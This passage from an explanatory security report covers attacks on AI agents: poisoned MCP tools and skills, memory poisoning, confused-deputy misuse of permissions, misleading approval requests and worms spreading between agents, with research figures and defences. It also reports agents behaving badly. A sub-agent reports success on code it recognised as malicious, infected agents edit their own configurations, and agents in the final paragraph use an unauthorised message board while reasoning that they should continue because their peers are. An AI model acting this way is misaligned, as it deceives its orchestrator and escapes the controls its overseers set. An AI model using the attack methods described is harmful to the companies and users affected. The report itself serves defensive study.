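Ox found that 22% of the MCP servers it flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs when someone installs or imports the package. Among the skills it flagged, the figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out.

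These are percentages of flagged components, so they do not mean that 22% of all MCP servers are poisoned. They also come from a security vendor whose chief executive concludes that companies need "a new model for software trust". A flag also means different things at different vendors. Another security company, Island, scanned 33,563 MCP server builds and reported at least one finding in 49% of them. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) notes that even the findings Island prioritised for review were not confirmed vulnerabilities.

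The 0% for skills is consistent with ClawHub's malware problem. A skill can contain no code that runs on installation but include instructions to install something else, and the malware arrives when the agent or its user follows them. A company that checks only for code that runs on installation would miss most of the skills in the *MalSkillBench* sample.

### Which supply-chain controls still work

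Companies already manage the risk of outside software by verifying where it comes from, using a fixed version, checking signatures and reviewing the contents. All four methods still help with agents, but they were designed mainly for code that a company can download and keep.

Source verification would have made ClawHavoc harder to carry out, since twelve anonymous accounts could not have posed as established publishers. But many agent components provide little to verify. Ox could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English* reports that 92% of packages with an identifiable owner had no link to a verified organisation. Even that link proves only that the organisation controls a web domain. A genuine publisher can also be compromised. Help Net Security describes how an attacker submitted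 a change to the code of Amazon's Q programming extension on GitHub, inserting instructions to wipe files and cloud resources.

Version pinning means using one fixed version until someone approves another. It works well for skills, which are usually static files, and for MCP servers that a company runs from its own copy. Many companies undo this protection by configuring a server to fetch the latest version every time the agent loads. Pinning a skill also does not pin any instructions or code that the skill loads from outside addresses as it runs, and these can change while the skill file stays the same. Snyk includes skills that do this in its categories of risk.

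A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It would stop an attacker from replacing a trusted supplier's tool on its way to the company, but it does not protect against a supplier who signs a malicious tool. According to Ox, 82% of the MCP servers in question were malicious in the first version it observed. Some may have changed before Ox first looked, but for most of them a company would have had no clean version to compare against, and signing and pinning would have preserved the malicious one.

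Of the four controls, only review can catch a tool that is malicious from the start, but automated review is unreliable. *After the Party* (2026) found that three security scanners gave conflicting results for 38% of the ClawHub skills that they all covered (23,702 of 61,990). Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner for tool descriptions rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine descriptions mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as recommending a newer one.

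Human reviewers may do better than scanners, at least for a small set of tools. Island's scan found about 14 tools per server build, so a company with ten servers would have roughly 140 descriptions to read. A reviewer who knows that a tax lookup tool should not mention payments can spot a problem that a general scanner would miss. Reviewers cannot see invisible text, but it failed in all 209 of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of it. However, a reviewer could easily approve a SEAL description, because advice on handling errors looks reasonable in almost any tool.

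### Tools that run on someone else's servers

Remote hosting weakens all of these controls. Ox found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, so companies couldn't independently verify the code. Even when a publisher posts its source code, a company can't confirm that the servers run that code or will continue to run it.

A company can still detect changes to a tool's description, because the server has to send the description to the agent. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, when the company first approves a tool. The company's program compares the hash of each new description with the stored one and blocks the tool if they differ. None of the frameworks they tested did this. The company has to make the comparison itself, because an attacker's server can't be relied on to announce changes. If a server can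 change its tools in the middle of a conversation, the program has to repeat the comparison every time the tool list arrives.

Comparing tool descriptions would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it would not reveal new code behind an unchanged description or a tool that starts returning malicious answers. To guard against these, a company has to run its own copy of the server or limit what the remote server can contribute.

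The manufacturer could do the latter quite easily for the tax-number lookup. Its developers could write the tool's description themselves and have ordinary code query the service and pass the agent only "valid" or "invalid". The service's operator could still give a wrong answer and would still see the tax numbers, but it could no longer put instructions in the agent's context. This approach would not suit a tool that is useful because of the text it returns, such as a document search.

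## Attacks that persist in an agent's memory

When the accounts-payable agent finishes an invoice, it may save a note for next time. Suppose a supplier's email mentions in passing that the manufacturer pays this supplier's delivery charges without matching them to an order. The claim is false, but the agent saves it as a fact about the supplier. Three weeks later the supplier emails an invoice with a large delivery charge, and the agent loads the note and doesn't match the charge to an order. The second email contains nothing suspicious, so an investigator who looks only at that day's messages will not find the attack.

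In memory poisoning, an attacker plants content in an agent's memory so that it affects later tasks. The attacker only has to trick the agent into saving the content once, and can then wait for the agent to use it.

### The memory cycle

Products differ in the details, but stored memory generally goes through five steps:

1. **Selection.** The agent or its program picks something to save.
2. **Transformation.** A model usually shortens or rewrites it, for example by turning an email into a one-line fact.
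3. **Storage.** The program adds the result to the memory store.
4. **Retrieval.** In a later task, the program loads the whole store or searches it for entries that resemble the task.
5. **Use.** The entries enter the context, where the model treats them as relevant background.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a test suite for memory poisoning, describes this cycle with two equations. After session *t*, the memory is M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>), where τ<sub>t</sub> is the session's record and U is everything the software does to save it. Before each session, the agent retrieves c<sub>t</sub> = ρ(M<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>), where x<sub>t</sub> is the user's request and ρ is the search. Because each new memory builds on the previous one, a poisoned entry can influence a later session, and the agent may then save that session's results too.

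Attackers can get content into an agent's memory in several ways. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four events that lead agents to save something. Someone may tell the agent to remember it, or the agent's standing instructions may tell it to keep whatever seems relevant. The program may save a summary when the context fills up. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable skill. Only the first event requires a command. In the other cases the model judges what is worth keeping, so a sentence that looks useful may be enough.

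A poisoned memory can also harm people other than the person who was using the agent when it was planted. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who talks to an agent once and leaves a record that the agent retrieves when other users ask about the same topic. The record could also arrive through a compromised tool. Repairing the tool would not protect later users, because the record would already be in memory.

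### Three neighbouring attacks

| Attack | What the attacker changes | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single injected prompt | The context of one run | Until the run ends, unless the agent reads the material again | Ending the run and removing the material |
| Memory poisoning | Notes the agent keeps for itself | As long as the agent retrieves the entry | Deleting the entry and anything based on it |
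| Poisoning a reference database | Documents the agent looks up | Until someone corrects the documents | Correcting or removing the documents |
| Poisoning training data | Examples a developer uses to train the model | As long as the company uses that model | Retraining or replacing the model |

Attackers often poison an agent's memory through indirect prompt injection, so the two attacks can be stages of one incident.

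An agent searches its memory for relevant text, much as it searches a reference database. But people usually maintain the database, while the agent writes its own memory, often without anyone reviewing it. Tian and colleagues add that a database tends to stay the same between updates, while memory keeps growing and the program combines retrieved entries in changing ways. Attacks tuned to a fixed database therefore transfer poorly to memory.

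Memory poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so a company can repair its own memory store without waiting for the model's developer.

### Six kinds of memory poisoning

Dash and colleagues traced the problem to nine weaknesses in models, prompts and software, including vague rules about what to save and the lack of any check between deciding to save something and storing it. They derived six classes of attack from these weaknesses and tested them on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, in 3,240 cases. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

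In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of attempts in which the agent saved the attacker's content. The second is the share of those saved entries that influenced a later session.

| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18%, 44% | 43%, 86% |
| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | 68%, 14% | 76%, 93% |
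| Repetition | The same claim several times, so that a summary keeps it | 45%, 11% | 85%, 70% |
| Plausible fact | A false statement that fits the agent's rules for saving | 8%, 6% | 65%, 42% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | 32%, 12% | 73%, 35% |
| Poisoned procedure | A task that leads the agent to save a harmful step in a skill | Not applicable | 58%, 62% |

The paper calls the first figure the attack success rate, although nothing harmful has happened at that point. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of attempts that worked from start to finish. That share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES across the classes.

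Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the agent decides to search for them. These features also make HERMES better at remembering useful things, so a company that copies OpenClaw's more restrictive design will lose some of that benefit.

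The researchers then tested four defences built to detect prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, precedents or procedures. DataFilter caught 23% and flagged more than half of the harmless texts. Adapting the defences to memory poisoning helped little, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 62%.

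These figures come from one model. In some of the tests, including those with email and web pages, the researchers pasted the malicious text into the context and labelled it as untrusted. A real agent would fetch the text itself, possibly without such a clear label. *MemPoison* (2026), which tested a wider range of models, also found that checks made when a memory is saved become much weaker once attackers go beyond directly corrupting an entry. Its harder cases include poison that combines several pieces and poison that stays dormant until a particular situation arises.

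### Three attacks that assume different access

Three 2026 studies report high success rates for attacks that give the attacker very different advantages. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted preferences that changed which tools an agent used and in what order. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) steered agents towards a risky tool without telling them to use it. The attack in *InjecMEM* was designed to make the agent give a fixed answer whenever someone raised a chosen topic.

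| | Xu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the agent | Ordinary conversation | Direct access to the store, or ordinary conversation | One interaction |
| Other advantages | None required | Knowledge of the memory software and tools | A copy of the agent's model, including its internals |
| Planted content | A preference about tools | Three records posing as a fact, an incident report and a policy | Topic words and a computer-optimised string |
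| Models tested | Three commercial models | Ten open and commercial models | Mainly small open models |
| Main result | 97–100% for tool choice, 53–69% for tool order | 51–86% with direct access | 36% from start to finish |

The attack by Xu and colleagues required the least of the attacker, yet their agents followed the planted preference almost every time. One reason is that memory is designed to make agents follow stored preferences. The agents' instructions also told them to prioritise these preferences, but without that sentence, success rates were still at least 94%.

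The harder step may be getting the preference into memory. When the researchers had a model summarise each conversation before saving it, the preference survived in only 61–64% of trials, but the attack worked whenever it survived. The results apply most directly to an agent that keeps one memory for several people. An outsider cannot normally chat with someone else's private assistant, so they would have to get the preference in through an email or web page.

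*MemMorph* shows why poisoned entries can be hard to spot. In one scenario, an agent must choose between examining a server's logs and shutting the server down. Both tools are legitimate, and the planted records only make the shutdown seem like the sensible choice. In one test, the attack succeeded in 79% of cases with three records of different kinds and in 59% with three of the same kind. A reviewer might also find a statistic more believable when an incident report and a company policy appear to support it.

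Direct access to the memory store is a large assumption, since the attacker must already have broken into the company's systems or its supplier's. But when Zhang and colleagues delivered the records through conversation instead, in tests on four of the models, the success rate fell by only 9.9 percentage points on average. Having another model audit the entries cut the success rate from 79% to 55%.

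Tian and colleagues' attack worked in 77% of cases once the agent had retrieved the poisoned record, but the agent often failed to retrieve it. The attack also depended on the exact model. A string optimised for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters never worked on the versions with 3 or 14 billion, although a string optimised on two sizes together worked on both. The researchers designed the attack for memory software that stores the original wording, so an agent that rewrites its notes could break the string.

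Harmless entries crowd out poisoned ones slowly, and a company can't count on them to remove the poison. Xu and colleagues found no decline in the poison's effect over more than 30 rounds, and their attack still worked in at least 92% of trials when they added 100 harmless entries. With 2,000 harmless entries in the store, *MemMorph*'s success rate was 43%. Tian and colleagues' agents retrieved the planted record for about 61% of first questions on the topic, but for only 35% of the first 50 questions.

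All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages may not hold for current models. Laboratory conditions can also make an attack look more effective than it would be in practice. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, because it needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times. Memory software that removes duplicates would have stopped it.

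Xu and colleagues also tested a defence that stores the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and tells the model that the rules take priority. On the LangChain framework, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8% against GPT-5 mini, but only to 64% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. On LlamaIndex, another framework, it had no effect for Gemini. The defence relied on the model to apply the priority, and the model sometimes treated a strongly worded preference as a rule. For the accounts-payable agent, it would be safer to have the payment tool reject any invoice without a matching order, regardless of what is in the agent's notes.

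### Recommendation poisoning

Companies are already trying to plant content in the memories of other people's AI assistants, mostly for marketing. Microsoft (2026) calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

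Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

The report is good evidence of attempts but much weaker evidence of their effects. Microsoft notes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract based on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft suggests the technique is already widespread, but finding 31 companies in one provider's email data does not show how many assistants have saved such an entry.

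The planted text appears in the box where users type, so an assistant may treat it as the user's own request. A defence that flags emails and web pages as untrusted could miss it. Asking the user to approve each new memory would work better, if the approval box showed the full entry.

Even a mild memory entry could help a more dangerous attacker. Microsoft points out that many of the promoted sites also have comment sections. An assistant whose memory lists the site as trusted may give extra weight to an instruction that a stranger leaves in the comments.

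### Screening the content and ranking by source

A company can try to block poisoned memories when the agent saves them or when it retrieves them. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested both approaches on Aegis, a memory product made by his own company. He measured how many questions the agent could still answer correctly, rather than how many attacks succeeded.

He used a standard memory test in which the answers are scattered through long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in ordinary language, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the agent's memory store, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

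Aegis screens everything before saving it, and it refused none of the 360. The screening did better in a separate test on indirect prompt injections, where its strongest configuration caught 83% and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious-looking words. The paper's summary gives the false alarm rate as 1.5%, but that figure belongs to a simpler configuration that caught 62%. Screening can detect a command or a password in a text, but it can't confirm that a user has 20 playlists rather than 15 unless it has another source to check against.

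The second control ranks memories partly by where they came from. Aegis labels each entry with its provenance, meaning the channel through which it arrived. A user's own messages rank as internal, while web pages and tool output are untrusted. The label says nothing about whether the entry is true. Leaving out some smaller terms, the ranking formula is:

score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust)

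Trust is 0.7 for internal entries and 0 for untrusted ones. Aegis originally used a similarity weight of 0.60 and a trust weight of 0.15, which gave internal entries a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. To overcome this, an untrusted entry needed a similarity advantage of 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the control made no measurable difference.

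Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the necessary advantage to 0.544. The effect on accuracy depended on what else the agent had learned from untrusted sources.

| Contents of the memory store | No ranking by source | Original weights | Stronger trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine entries and 360 false ones | 30% | 32% | 48% |
| The same, with about a fifth of the irrelevant genuine entries also marked untrusted | 32% | Not tested | 70% |
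| No false entries, but the genuine answers marked untrusted | 86% | Not tested | 4% |

The 70% overstates the control's effect, because the ranking also removed irrelevant entries that made questions harder to answer. In the last row there was no attack, yet the agent lost almost all its knowledge. It usually answered that it didn't know, which is better than a false answer but still makes the memory useless.

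That last case is extreme, but the accounts-payable agent is close to it. Most of what the agent learns about suppliers comes from suppliers, so a system that ranks untrusted entries far down would do the same to most of the agent's useful notes. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material can come from untrusted sources, which would leave room for both trusted and untrusted entries, but he has not built or tested this.

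He tested one product against an attacker who did not adapt, so a determined attacker would probably do better. His commercial interest is less worrying than usual because the main findings reflect badly on his own product.

The labels can also fail. Karunanidhi cites Yedidel Louck's argument that an attacker can launder untrusted content through the agent's own summaries. If the agent reads a supplier's email and writes a note about it, the software might label the note as the agent's own work. The label has to record where the information originally came from, even after the agent has rewritten it several times.

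Provenance may be more useful for limiting what a memory can authorise than for deciding whether the agent sees it. The agent could use a note based on a supplier's email to recall that delivery is billed separately, but that note should never be enough to justify changing bank details or skipping a check.

### Cleaning up after an attack

Ending a conversation removes injected instructions from the agent's context, but not any that were saved to its memory store. An incident team that suspects memory poisoning has to find the stored entry, remove it and trace what the agent did because of it. In the meantime, the team should stop the agent from saving memories or acting on them.

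In their experiments, Xu and colleagues cleared the conversation, started a new session and gave the agent a harmless task. The same steps are a useful first test when an agent misbehaves. If it still misbehaves after them, but behaves normally with its memory switched off, the cause is probably in its memory.

The team then has to search summaries and skills the agent wrote for itself, as well as saved facts. Searching for the attacker's exact words may fail because the agent may have rewritten them. For recommendation poisoning, Microsoft suggests searching emails, chat messages and click records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match shows that someone received or clicked such a link, but the team still has to check whether the assistant saved anything.

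An agent can still retrieve a planted memory after being told to disregard it, so the entry itself has to be deleted. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents returned to the planted preference in every trial after the researchers corrected them in the conversation. Microsoft 365 Copilot lets users view and delete individual memories or turn memory off. A team may also need to remove the original email or web page, or the agent could read it and save the same claim again.

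Deleting a poisoned entry may leave others that the agent based on it. HERMES revises its skills as it uses them, and Dash and colleagues warn that it can build later steps around a poisoned skill. Restoring an older copy of the whole store is more thorough, but the company has to know when the poison arrived and loses every useful note saved since the copy was made. Karunanidhi could return his test store to its exact earlier state because he had recorded the identifier of every false memory. A company can't expect to have such a list after a real attack, so its software has to log the source, time and identifier of each entry as the agent saves it.

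To trace the entry's effects, the team needs a list of every session that retrieved it, including other users' sessions if they share the memory. Records of memory searches can help narrow the list for an agent like OpenClaw. An agent like HERMES loads its memory at the start of each session, so every session since the entry appeared is suspect. The team then has to check what the agent did and what new memories it saved in each session on the list.

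At the manufacturer, the finance team would have to go back through the delivery charges the agent approved while the false note was in its memory, match each one to an order by hand, and try to recover any payment that should not have gone out.

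## What a hijacked agent can do with its permissions

An attacker who influences the accounts-payable agent, whether through an email, a tool description or an old note, still has no account at the manufacturer and can't log in to the payment system or open the supplier database. The agent can do both, so the damage depends on what the company allows it to do.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where Tymshare stored its billing records.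 One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when its developers wrote it. The trouble was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission to write to the directory, and couldn't indicate which one it was using for each file. He proposed that programs use capabilities, references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have had no capability for the billing file and so couldn't have passed one to the compiler.

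An agent mixes authority in a similar way. It may hold the company's credentials, work for an employee and read a stranger's email, all in one context. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a model's decisions are less predictable than an ordinary program's, and that the attacker's request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command.

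*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent accesses a resource for a user, and the agent has permission to access it but the user doesn't. For example, an employee who has no access to the HR database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent looks them up with its own access.

This definition leaves out attacks in which an outsider obtains data that the user is allowed to see. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes one against an email assistant. A user asked for a summary of recent mail, and one of the emails led the assistant to send the contents of dozens of others, some of them financial, legal or medical, to a form the attacker controlled. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw. Checking the user's permissions would stop the employee who wants to see salaries but not this attack, because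 the user was allowed to read all of those emails.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

A company can let an agent act with its user's permissions or give the agent its own identity and permissions. Either way, the agent needs a credential, which may last for minutes or years.

| Arrangement | What limits the harm | What an attacker may still gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's permissions | What that user can access | All of that user's data and tools, which for a finance director may be a great deal |
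| The agent's own identity | What the company has granted the agent | Access that neither the user nor the attacker has |
| A long-lived token or key | What the token allows, until someone revokes it | The same access from another computer, if the attacker copies it |

A delegated credential lets an agent act for a user within certain limits. Surapani and colleagues point out that these limits are usually too coarse to describe a task. Permission to send email, for example, doesn't specify who may receive it or what it may contain. A hijacked agent can therefore stay within its limits while doing something the user never wanted.

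*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft as a separate threat from the confused deputy. Stopping a hijacked agent cuts off an attacker who can act only through it, but an attacker who has copied the agent's token can keep using it until it expires or someone revokes it. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. They help less against a hijacked agent, which can prepare a fraudulent payment within seconds of receiving a valid token. A token may also remain valid after its intended task has ended.

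Arrakis Security's 2026 data suggest that companies leave a lot of unused access in place. Of the enabled agents in its customers' systems, 44% had not run in 180 days, according to Help Net Security. Someone outside the organisation could still start about a quarter of these inactive agents through a web address that did not verify the caller's identity. An attacker who starts a forgotten agent can use whatever access its stored credentials provide, and may go unnoticed for some time because nobody is expecting the agent's output.

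These figures describe weaknesses among one vendor's customers, not break-ins. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covers an assessment of a different sample of 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Nearly all of them met the conditions for a single hostile document to take them over.

### Misuse of an allowed tool

A hijacked agent can do damage by using one of its normal tools with inputs the attacker chose. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent has and deciding whether it may make a particular call. For example, an agent that updates payout accounts needs a tool for doing so, but whether it may enter a particular account number is a separate decision, which many systems leave to the model.

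Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent has, but none, by default, checked the values in each call against a policy and blocked unauthorised calls. Developers can add their own checks. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that replaced the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the model's output for this test himself, so the result shows what the framework allows but not how often a model would request it.

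His data on the models' behaviour come from a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which the planted text presented a harmful call as necessary for the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the call in an average of 18.9% of trials, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. Mistral Large attempted it in 45.9% of trials when the call appeared to be part of the task, but in 2.7% when the instruction was crude.

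These attempts took place in a sandbox, and results varied widely within both groups. Mellafe Zuvic is also an independent researcher promoting a control of his own. Still, his results suggest that a company choosing a cheap model for routine invoices could be giving payment tools to one of the models easiest to steer.

Checking each call separately can miss harm that depends on a sequence of calls. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, and a company may allow both actions. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if an agent may use a channel that the attacker can observe, a monitor that ignores both the content and the amount of data sent through it can't prevent leaks. The tax-number lookup is such a channel if the attacker operates the service.

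### Running code

Many agents can write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. An attacker who gets such an agent to run their own code is no longer restricted to the agent's tools. The code can use any file, stored key or network connection that its environment allows.

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how Salt Labs found a way in 2026 to hijack Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail, by email. Manus flagged the researchers' first hidden instructions to the owner as malicious, but according to Salt Labs, it had already been trying to follow them when a security mechanism interrupted it. The researchers then disguised the content so that Manus would have to decode it. Manus was apparently trying only to decode and display the email, but in doing so it ran the content as code on a server, and it warned the owner only afterwards.

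The researchers ran a harmless test statement and reported the flaw, which the company has fixed. Their test shows that text from a stranger could be run as code, but not how much data a real attacker could have reached. It also shows that a warning that arrives after a hijacked agent has acted can help the owner start an investigation but can't prevent the action.

Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier problem with Manus. Planted instructions could make the agent use one of its allowed tools to open part of its machine to the internet, without asking anyone to confirm. The attacker could then try to get into the environment where the agent runs its code.

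### Misleading requests for approval

Companies often require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. An attacker who has hijacked the agent can then try to get that approval through a misleading request. For example, an accounts-payable agent might ask a finance clerk to approve a payment marked "regular supplier, details updated". If the clerk approves it without checking the account, the clerk becomes a second "confused deputy", tricked like the agent into using legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf.

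Surapani and colleagues argue that asking only "Allow this action?" recreates the original problem. They recommend showing the action, its inputs, the type of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The sources may be the most useful of these, since a clerk is more likely to hesitate if the screen shows that the new bank details came from an email received that morning. The program should take this information from its own records, not from the model's summary.

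In the WhatsApp demonstration, the approval box hid the stolen messages off to one side. An approval can also cover more than the user realises. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 14 public reports of failures in the approval system of OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent. In one case, a user who chose "Always Allow" for a harmless command also approved the program that runs all other commands. Another operator found that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day and switched to a less strict setting.

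The security company Trail of Bits reports that it bypassed human approval for system commands on three agent platforms. This and the OpenClaw reports show that approval systems can fail in practice, but not how often a person who sees an accurate request still approves something harmful.

### Instructions passed to another agent

In some systems, an orchestrator agent plans a task and assigns parts of it to sub-agents, which may have different tools and credentials. An attacker who hijacks one agent can try to use it to influence the others.

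Surapani and colleagues describe an attack that could happen at a company like the manufacturer. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in a mailbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The orchestrator passes the instruction to a finance agent but omits the fact that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can verify that the request came from the finance agent, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted it.

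Arrakis found agents in its customers' systems that could pass tasks to other agents that had their own credentials. The first agent receives the results without holding the second agent's permissions, so a review of the first agent's permissions would not reveal what it can obtain through the second. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* adds that current agent frameworks have no standard way to decide how much one agent should trust another.

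Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that an attack can also travel upwards, from a sub-agent to the orchestrator. They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with models from OpenAI and Google. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to open a web page that contained a false error message. The sub-agent reported the error as genuine, and the orchestrator's attempt to solve it led the system to download and run a malicious file.

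The researchers ran each combination of framework, model and wording ten times. The malicious code ran in an average of 45% to 64% of trials across models, depending on the setup, with individual models ranging from 2% to 100%. (The individual results for AutoGen imply somewhat higher averages than the paper reports.) Older prompt injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. When the researchers asked for malicious code directly, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran any, but it ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of the web page trials.

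A sub-agent's caution may not protect the whole system. In several Crew AI trials, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. All four models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so the percentages are probably out of date. But orchestrators still depend on their sub-agents' reports to decide what to do next.

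### How far attacks have spread between agents

In the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, the attack stayed within one system. A worm goes further, because each agent it infects tries to infect others. Zhang, Wei and colleagues built one called AgentWorm and tested it on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. They infected only the first agent themselves, so any further infections had to come from infected agents.

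A trial counted as a success only if the next agent saved the malicious instructions in its configuration, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. The researchers ran 50 trials of each combination of five models, three ways of spreading and three harmful tasks, for a total of 2,250. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. It spread best when the infected agent recommended a malicious skill, which worked in 82% of trials. The worm could try each agent up to three times, which raised its success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

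The researchers also ran 90 chains to see how many agents in a row, up to five, the worm could infect. It reached 4.8 agents on average when it spread through skills and 4.1 when it spread through a web address. The average fell to 3.0 when agents had to repeat the instructions in their own messages, because the instructions became vaguer each time.

Restricting the commands that agents could run stopped the worm's harmful tasks but not its spread. Agents could still edit their own configurations and pass on the worm's instructions, so a company that monitored only for damage could miss an infected agent. Running the tools in a sandbox that discarded such edits stopped the worm completely, but none of the 82 public configuration files the researchers examined had this setting switched on.

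Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found much weaker spread in a different kind of test. They had six agents collaborate on a software project and gave one of them a belief to spread, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. An automated search refined the text that gave that agent the belief. The infected agent could only send messages, and another agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief.

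Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones. The AI supremacy belief spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could contact only one colleague, the belief rarely reached the rest of the team. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped the spread almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

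Warnings worked less well against AgentWorm, and even the most specific one only cut its success rate from 65% to 37% on the four models tested. One likely reason is that AgentWorm's instructions resembled ordinary setup steps, and once an agent had saved them, they were in the same trusted configuration as the warning. The tests also used different models and definitions of infection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) distinguishes agents that have adopted the attacker's goal from those that have also kept enough of the attack to spread it. Only the second group can keep the attack spreading, so a count of agents that repeat an attacker's idea may overstate the danger.

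The most alarming claim about AgentWorm comes from a projection. Zhang, Wei and colleagues estimated what would happen if it reached all 40,000 or so active copies of OpenClaw. In their model, the share of agents infected in the long run is

1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] ÷ ln(1 + k × s)

where γ is the share of infected agents that people clean up in each round, k is the number of other agents each one contacts, and s is the worm's success rate. With 5% cleaned up per round, five contacts and Kimi-K2.5's success rate of 40%, about 95% of agents end up infected. Cleaning up half of them in each round lowers this to 37%.

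Only the success rate comes from the experiment. The researchers expect it to be lower outside the laboratory, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice strange requests. The result depends heavily on the number of contacts. With one contact per round and a 5% success rate, the worm would die out by the same formula even if people cleaned up only 5% of infected agents. The experiment supports the claim that a worm can pass through several OpenClaw agents in a row, but the collapse of a whole network remains hypothetical.

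Some evidence from outside these experiments also suggests that agents can influence each other on a large scale, although no attacker was involved. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agents all belonged to one company's tests, so the incident provides little evidence about whether an attack could spread from one company's agents to another's.

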